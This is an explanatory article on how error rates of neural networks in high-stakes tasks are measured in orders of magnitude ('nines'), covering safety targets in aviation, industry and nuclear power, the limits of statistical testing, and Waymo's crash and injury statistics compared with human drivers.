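# Measured error rates of neural networks on high-stakes tasks, in orders of magnitude

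## How errors are counted in nines, and what safety-critical targets require

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. Neural networks now drive taxis, compare faces with passport photographs, read mammograms, transcribe speech and draft legal research. No programmer wrote the rules they follow, so people can't work out how often a network will fail from its code. They have to run it and divide the number of failures by the number of attempts.

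Dividing gives the error rate, which is the number of failures over the number of opportunities to fail. If a network mislabels 20 of 1,000 photographs, its error rate is 0.02 per photograph. Where failure matters a great deal, acceptable error rates are so small that percentages become hard to read (99.99% and 99.9999% look alike and differ by a factor of 100), and engineers count "nines" instead. Success 90% of the time is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three. In general:

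nines = −log₁₀(error rate)

An error rate of 0.001 is three nines, or 99.9% accuracy. The photograph network's error rate of 0.02 is about 1.7 nines. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures.

Researchers have recently begun to apply nines to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *New Paper*, a 2026 essay on agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents need three to five nines before they can work on their own in high-stakes settings. They also expect each additional nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before. They present both claims as judgements. If the second is roughly right, the number of nines is a fair measure of the work still to do and a percentage is a very poor one, because going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

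### The denominator

An error rate means little without its denominator, the unit used to count opportunities to fail, such as a mile, an hour, an image, a word, or a task. The same system can have quite different numbers of nines under different denominators.

Human driving is a good example, and it also supplies the human benchmark for driverless cars, meaning the error rate of people who do the same task. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, start from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles that year, which works out at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To turn a rate per mile into a rate per hour, multiply by the speed. At 25 miles per hour, the average that Kalra and Paddock assume for a test fleet:

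1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 25 miles per hour ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

So human driving has 8.0 nines per mile, 6.6 per hour, and about four per year of 10,000 miles. The hourly figure also depends on the assumed speed. At 60 miles per hour, the hourly rate would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 6.2 nines.

Computer control systems show a wider spread because they make so many small decisions. If a program fails on each input independently with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np for very small p. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, apply this to a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. The mission contains 360,000 inputs, so the permitted failure rate is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.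 The same requirement is therefore nine nines per mission, ten per hour and 14.6 per input.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Many systems can err either by missing something that is present (a false negative) or by reporting something that is absent (a false positive). In an invented example, 10,000 people take a screening test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test misses 10 of the 100, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it finds) is 90%, or one nine. It also gives false positives for 198 of the 9,900 healthy people, so its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) is 98%, or 1.7 nines.

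The choice of denominator can also make a test look better than it is. Ten misses among 100 ill people is one nine, while ten misses among 10,000 people examined is three. Both ways of counting missed cancers are legitimate in breast screening. Combining missed cases and false alarms into a single error rate is more misleading. The test is wrong about 208 people in all, so its overall accuracy is 97.9%, but a "test" that cleared everybody without examining them would be wrong about only 100 and score 99%.

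Most such systems produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. The invented test might then miss 5 cases instead of 10, but raise 495 false alarms instead of 198. The network is the same at both thresholds, so readers can learn very little about how good it is from a false negative rate without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

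### What the targets are in aviation, industry and nuclear power

The best-known numeric target in safety engineering, one in a billion, comes from aviation. US rules require that any catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can show this in an advisory circular, which is not legally binding. The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), counts a condition as extremely improbable if its average chance of occurring in an hour of flight is "on the order of 1 x 10-9 or less". A condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. For hazardous conditions, the next most severe category, the limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and for major ones it is 10⁻⁵.

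The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of every means of controlling pitch, though people often quote it for a whole aircraft or a part. A single pump or computer may fail far more often than that, provided that other equipment takes over. A whole aircraft has many catastrophic failure conditions, and their probabilities add up.

The FAA traces the 10⁻⁹ target to British regulators working on the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target therefore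 rests on a rough estimate and a round number. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and adds that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough by itself to justify a design, and it does not make the design acceptable if experience shows that the failure condition does occur.

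At 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, human driving falls between the Concorde figures for a whole aircraft, which are a budget of 10⁻⁷ for systems failures and a rate of 10⁻⁶ for severe accidents of every kind. The comparison is loose, since one air accident can kill hundreds of people. The apparent gap between a driver's six or seven nines per hour and an airliner's nine arises partly because the airliner's figure covers only one failure condition out of a hundred, while the driver's covers all of driving.

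Factories, refineries and railways use a different scheme. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A level is assigned to a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?*, which reprints text from the standard's publisher, calls the level "a property of a safety function", so strictly speaking, neither a whole system, such as a plant, nor a component, such as a sensor, can have a SIL.

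The standard also measures failure in two ways, as explained by Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company. It uses the average probability of failure on demand for safety functions that can sit idle for years, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those that act frequently or all the time. In Intertek's reproduction of the 2010 edition, the SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the minimum is four nines per demand or eight nines per hour. These two limits are nearly equivalent for a function called on about once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so if such a function fails one time in 10,000, it fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

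*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without specifying whether this is per demand or per hour. The actual limit is 10⁻⁴ per demand or 10⁻⁸ per hour, and 10⁻⁵ is the lower edge of the per-demand band.

For nuclear reactors the usual figure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC 1997) proposed a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor year as a subsidiary safety objective. The objectives above it concern effects on public health, which are much harder to calculate. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, describes the core damage figure as a stand-in for deaths from cancer in later years. A second figure, 10⁻⁵ per year for a large early release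 of radioactivity, stands in for deaths soon after an accident.

These reactor figures apply to a whole system, so every route to core damage counts against the same 10⁻⁴. They are widely used, but an NRC policy paper describes the safety goals as generic and not as a basis for specific licensing decisions. According to a later NRC document, in 2000 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to make preventing severe core damage a separate qualitative safety goal. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as for the once-a-year safety function. A hundred reactors that only just met this target would average about one damaged core per century.

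The table below collects the upper limits from the FAA, Intertek, the NRC and EPRI.

| Target | Upper limit | Nines | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, major failure condition | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | 5 | each failure condition |
| Airliner, hazardous failure condition | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 7 | each failure condition |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure condition | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 9 | each failure condition |
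| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ per demand or 10⁻⁵ per hour | 1 or 5 | one safety function |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² per demand or 10⁻⁶ per hour | 2 or 6 | one safety function |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ per demand or 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 or 7 | one safety function |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ per demand or 10⁻⁸ per hour | 4 or 8 | one safety function |
| Reactor, core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 4 | the whole reactor |
| Reactor, large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 5 | the whole reactor |

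### How many trials it takes to show a given number of nines

If a system has run many times without failing, its error rate is clearly low, but we cannot conclude that it is zero. We can use a simple method to work out how low we may claim it to be.

Let p be the probability of failure on each trial, with the trials independent of one another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the p for which that chance is only 5%:

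(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the formula the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The table lists the number of trials needed for two to nine nines, calculated from the exact equation, and how long they would take if run one after another.

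| Nines | Error rate | Failure-free trials needed | At one trial per second | At one trial per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 5 minutes | 12 days |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 3.5 days | 34 years |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 35 days | 340 years |
| 7 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 11 months | 3,400 years |
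| 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 9.5 years | 34,000 years |
| 9 | 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 95 years | 340,000 years |

These are minimum figures. A single failure raises the required number of trials from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and 99% confidence requires 4.6/p even with no failures. The derivation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of later use, so a million failure-free miles on dry motorways support a claim only about dry motorways.

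### Why testing alone cannot reach the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. Software has its faults from the start, rather than developing them through wear as a pump does, and it fails when an input reaches one of them. The failures still look random from outside because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so software can be said to have a failure rate. The same is true of a neural network whose weights no longer change.

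Their example system, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a single failure. Running ten copies in parallel would reduce this to 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies to 114 years. A good estimate requires far more than one failure, so the test would have to run even longer.

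Even an accurate forecast of how software will improve does not remove the need for very long tests, because rare bugs take a long time to appear. A "reliability growth model" makes such a forecast by extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the decline well. It implied that the program would reach the target after the removal of 23 bugs, and that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in that experiment, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli also argue that redundancy does not solve the problem, since no feasible test can establish that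 separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

Butler and Finelli allow that testing takes less time when a system rarely receives inputs in use but testers can replay them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight control, which takes ten or more inputs a second. A network that reads X-rays is closer to the favourable case, because testers can feed it images much faster than any hospital produces them. But testers would run short of trustworthy diagnoses, since they need one for every image. Butler and Finelli also point out that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

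They conclude that a program might well have nine nines, but no test of practical length would show it. They write that one must therefore either accept a more modest requirement or give up on establishing the number by experiment, and that neither choice is appealing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise finds that the reliability levels one can scientifically justify claiming for software are "relatively modest".

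Aviation has in effect taken the second choice. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance" instead. They write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. It is unclear how far this method can apply to neural networks, because training doesn't produce a design that an engineer could check line by line against the requirements.

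Kalra and Paddock made the corresponding calculation for driverless cars, using the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. They worked out how many miles a fleet would have to drive to meet each of three standards of proof.

Under the rule of three, the easiest standard, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse than the human one. That takes about 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same 100 cars 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars are in fact 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes 11 billion miles and about 500 years. For cars only 5% safer, it takes 215 billion miles.

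No fleet of 100 driverless cars existed in 2016, and Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. A larger fleet would need proportionally fewer years but the same number of miles. More common failures are much easier to measure. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show that a fleet matches that rate. Reported crashes occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without one are enough. A company can therefore have solid evidence about its crash rate and almost none about its death rate. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in the US.

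One objection to the calculation is that it ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, makes this point on behalf of a group that had reworked the problem. Nobody puts a car on the road without many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This seems right, and it can reduce the miles needed. But the message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

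### Low stakes and high stakes in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, care about very small error rates because retraining can correct a system that makes many small mistakes but can't undo an irreversible one. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* uses this distinction to split the alignment problem into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A system may then behave badly for a while when conditions change, but retraining corrects it before the total harm becomes large. In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up. Over T decisions,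 the loss compared with a well-aligned system should grow no faster than ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. (For neural networks, he has only a heuristic argument for this, not a proof.) The bound is only meaningful while ρk, the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. He notes that low-stakes errors can still add up to a disaster if people can't understand what the systems are doing. When stakes are high, the right measure is the chance of even one failure over the whole period of use, rather than the average. A system that makes a billion decisions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of irreversible harm, has a 63% chance of causing it at least once.

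## Crash and injury rates of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis use neural networks to drive. Most of the evidence on how often they crash concerns Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human behind the wheel) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

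### How Waymo builds the comparison

The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including many too minor for a human driver to report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. In June 2025 NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes that cause under $1,000 of damage and no injury. No benchmark for human drivers excludes the same crashes, so Waymo (2025) dropped its comparison of damage-only crashes. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and Waymo's main comparisons use only these.

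Waymo sorts the crashes by outcome: any reported injury, an airbag deployment in any vehicle, an airbag deployment in the Waymo itself, and serious injury or worse. The last category requires a police report that lists someone as killed or with an "incapacitating" injury. A crash counts no matter who caused it or whether the injured person was inside the Waymo. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing or was parked in a legal space, because police databases leave out such vehicles too.

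Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-recorded crashes and estimates of total mileage in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive, so a district with a fifth of Waymo's miles counts for a fifth of the benchmark. The weighting matters because drivers crash far more often per mile in a dense city centre than in a suburb.

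Both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Waymo's mileage usually includes only one of the cars in a collision, so a fair human rate also counts each crashed vehicle. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by total miles makes human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

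NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for these crashes by a factor of about 1.47 (100/68). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' safety slightly.

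### The figures through June 2026

The table lists the rates from Waymo's June 2026 release and their equivalents in nines. The last column is based on an assumed average speed of 25 miles per hour, as in the earlier calculation for human driving.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo, nines per mile | Human, nines per mile | Waymo, nines per hour |
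|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Airbag in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 7.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 0.21 | 95% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

An 82% reduction is about three-quarters of a nine, and a 95% reduction is about 1.3 nines. The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 2 injury crashes involving no other vehicle, compared with 72 expected. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a much smaller reduction. A careful driver can avoid hitting other cars more easily than being hit by them.

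The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. In the release through March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers over 220.6 million miles, a difference of 47. This implies about 50 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo, or about 1.4 per 100 million miles for Waymo. The June release reported 94.8% fewer, a difference of 55, which implies 58 expected crashes and again 3 for Waymo. Waymo's percentages for individual cities also imply three crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in the other three areas.

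With so few events, chance could have moved the rate a long way. The usual way to express this is a Poisson interval, which applies to counts of rare and independent events. Its lower end is the average at which a count of three or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the average at which three or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time. For a count of three these are 0.6 and 8.8. The June figures then give:

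3 ÷ 271.3 million miles ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or 8.0 nines (95% interval 7.5 to 8.6)

1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 25 miles per hour ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 6.6 nines (6.1 to 7.2)

If the benchmark of 58 is exact, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%. Waymo's rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles is almost the same as the US road death rate, but it counts vehicles in crashes with a serious injury or death, while the death rate counts people killed. Per hour, Waymo's rate is about one and a half orders of magnitude higher than SIL 4 allows for a single safety function, but it includes harm caused by other people's mistakes, which the SIL figure excludes.

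Earlier results were similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer over its first 170 million miles, through December 2025. The table below gives the crash counts these percentages imply. The count for the 56.7-million-mile study assumes a human rate of 0.23 per million miles, the rate in Waymo's release covering data through March 2026.

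| Data through | Rider-only miles | Reduction | Expected from human drivers | Observed | Rate per 100 million miles (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% | 13 | 2 | 3.5 (0.4 to 12.7) |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% | 38 | 3 | 1.8 (0.4 to 5.2) |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 50 | 3 | 1.4 (0.3 to 4.0) |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 58 | 3 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.2) |

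The intervals overlap almost completely, so the rise from 85% to 95% is weak evidence that the cars have improved. The percentage has risen since December only because Waymo's data now include 100 million more miles and no additional crashes.

The serious-injury count may also lag. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" and leaves it out of the total. In June 2026 a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with injuries that Waymo reported to NHTSA as serious (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the report). The Phoenix count is still one. Two more crashes with reported serious injuries came after the June cut-off. In July a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian and then a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian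 on Venice Boulevard*), and in October another car hit a stationary Waymo in Atlanta, according to The Machine Record. If police reports confirm all three injuries as serious, the total will double from three to six, which would still be far below the benchmark.

### The insurance institute's estimate

Waymo raises the human crash numbers to allow for unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, instead removed crashes that a human driver would not have reported from the robotaxi data (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

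The researchers started with 1,692 records that companies had filed for July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. As a check, they looked at whether the police had become involved, which had happened in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, so the sorting seems to have been reasonably consistent.

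Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The cars had 5.9 nines per mile and the human drivers had 5.4.

This 68% is lower than Waymo's 82% and 95% mostly because it covers police-reportable crashes, many of them minor, and Waymo's cars do best at avoiding serious crashes. For crashes with injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

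Despite that agreement, Waymo and the institute use very different human benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. The gaps are smaller in Phoenix (1.95 and 1.33) and Los Angeles (2.49 and 1.73), where Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without that correction, Waymo's San Francisco benchmark would still be about 3.6 times as high as the institute's. This is probably because the institute used the average for the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. That difference would also help explain why the institute found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix.

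Waymo's weighting seems fairer to me in principle, but the size of the gap makes it worth asking how much depends on it.

 

San Francisco accounts for about 33 of the 58 serious-injury crashes expected from human drivers. Dividing its share by 3.6 would reduce it to about 9 and the total to about 34. The taxis' three crashes would still be 91% fewer than that, so the main result holds even with a very unfavourable benchmark.

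### Whose errors the crash rate counts

This crash rate includes crashes that other people caused, so it is not quite the software's error rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 driverless crashes. Ten crashes in 50 million miles is about 6.7 nines, compared with 5.9 for all 64. Journalists at Understanding AI read the reports and reached similar conclusions. *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* covered 45 crashes, three of which happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covered another 78 that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026.

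These judgements all rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested how this can affect a reader's judgement by having a language model classify the descriptions and comparing its answers with the separate coded fields in each report. In 26 crashes, the coded point of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. In 7.5% of the crashes with a coded injury, the description didn't mention the injury, so the model classed the crash as not worth reporting to the police.

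Jang's main analysis avoids the problem by using the coded fields. In rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, human-driven cars are the striking vehicle as often as the struck one. Automated cars were the striking vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). So automated cars seem to cause a much smaller share of their rear-end crashes than human-driven cars do, unless they brake in ways that make other drivers more likely to hit them. Jang found no sign of this in the data but could not rule it out.

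### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own researchers produced most of the published comparisons, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. But the law requires it to report crashes, it publishes the list of reports behind each figure, and the insurance institute found a similar reduction in injuries using a separate method. Goodall, an outside researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, called Waymo the best of the companies at this kind of work. The mileage data is weaker because no US rule requires companies to report it, so the institute had to use Waymo's figures too.

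Critics also question the human benchmark because it includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, which makes it easier to beat than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, found that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, but the study only partly addresses the criticism because the drivers of recent models can also include drunk drivers.

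Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for driverless taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early robotaxi crash rates in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers, but its data included only about a million driverless Waymo miles. At its current rate, Waymo would average less than one injury crash over that distance. Waymo says no public data exist for comparing robotaxis with professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

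Waymo's cars can request information from a human agent in confusing situations, though Waymo cites an outside audit that found the cars to be autonomous by industry standards. The measured crash rates therefore reflect the combined performance of the neural networks, the rest of the car and the human agents. This hardly matters to passengers, who use the whole service, but the networks alone would presumably do worse, by an amount these rates don't measure.

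Waymo's cars may also drive on easier roads. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that they use only urban roads mapped in advance. Both benchmarks exclude freeways, and Waymo's also matches districts, but neither adjusts for time of day or speed limit. Speed limit could matter a good deal, since nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of the human ones, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Lighting, however, may have been harder for Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, against 27% of the human ones. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

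Injury rates are also harder to compare because a robotaxi between fares has nobody inside to injure. Among the more severe driverless crashes that Jang studied, 28% caused an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% for robotaxis with people inside. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury, but they don't explain the lower number of crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's 82% reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

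### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The insurance institute's figures support this. In the four urban areas it studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about one Waymo vehicle would have been in a fatal crash over the 50 million miles in the study. None were, but there would be about a one-in-three chance of that result even at the human rate.

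Human drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has counted can have been fatal. If all three were, the result would be unremarkable, because a driver with the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. If only one was, the probability of so few would be below 2%, which would be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers.

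At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo in these areas. According to Understanding AI, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). That death falls outside both the period and the five areas of Waymo's comparison.

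Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a death rate no worse than that of human drivers, but their figure assumes that nobody dies. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids common causes of death such as speeding and drunkenness, but the simulations cannot reveal fatal errors that human drivers don't make.

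### Faults that the whole fleet shares

Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past such buses. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said that every car had the corrected software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

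Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions with school buses or children, so illegal passes of stopped school buses do not appear in the crash rates. The relevant error rate is the number of illegal passes per stopped school bus the cars meet, not per mile. That rate could be very high even if the rate of serious crashes per mile were very low.

A second recall followed in June 2026, after several Waymos drove past closed ramps into construction zones. It covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Shared software therefore also has an advantage, since a company can correct thousands of cars in two weeks if the correction works.

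Shared faults also weaken the statistics, because the Poisson interval treats crashes as independent and a bad software release could cause several at once. Waymo pools miles from all its releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. A dangerous new release could therefore do a lot of harm before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles.

### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese fleets

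These sources give no comparable rate for any company other than Waymo, because a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation. It stopped driverless service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Amazon's Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes between 2021 and 2024, none of them in driverless operation. Zoox's low count may only mean that it drove few miles.

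Jang's method doesn't require mileage data because it compares types of crash rather than crash rates. Even with the largest operator excluded, automated cars rear-ended other vehicles only 0.14 times as often as they were rear-ended (interval 0 to 0.45). This ratio doesn't measure how often those cars crash.

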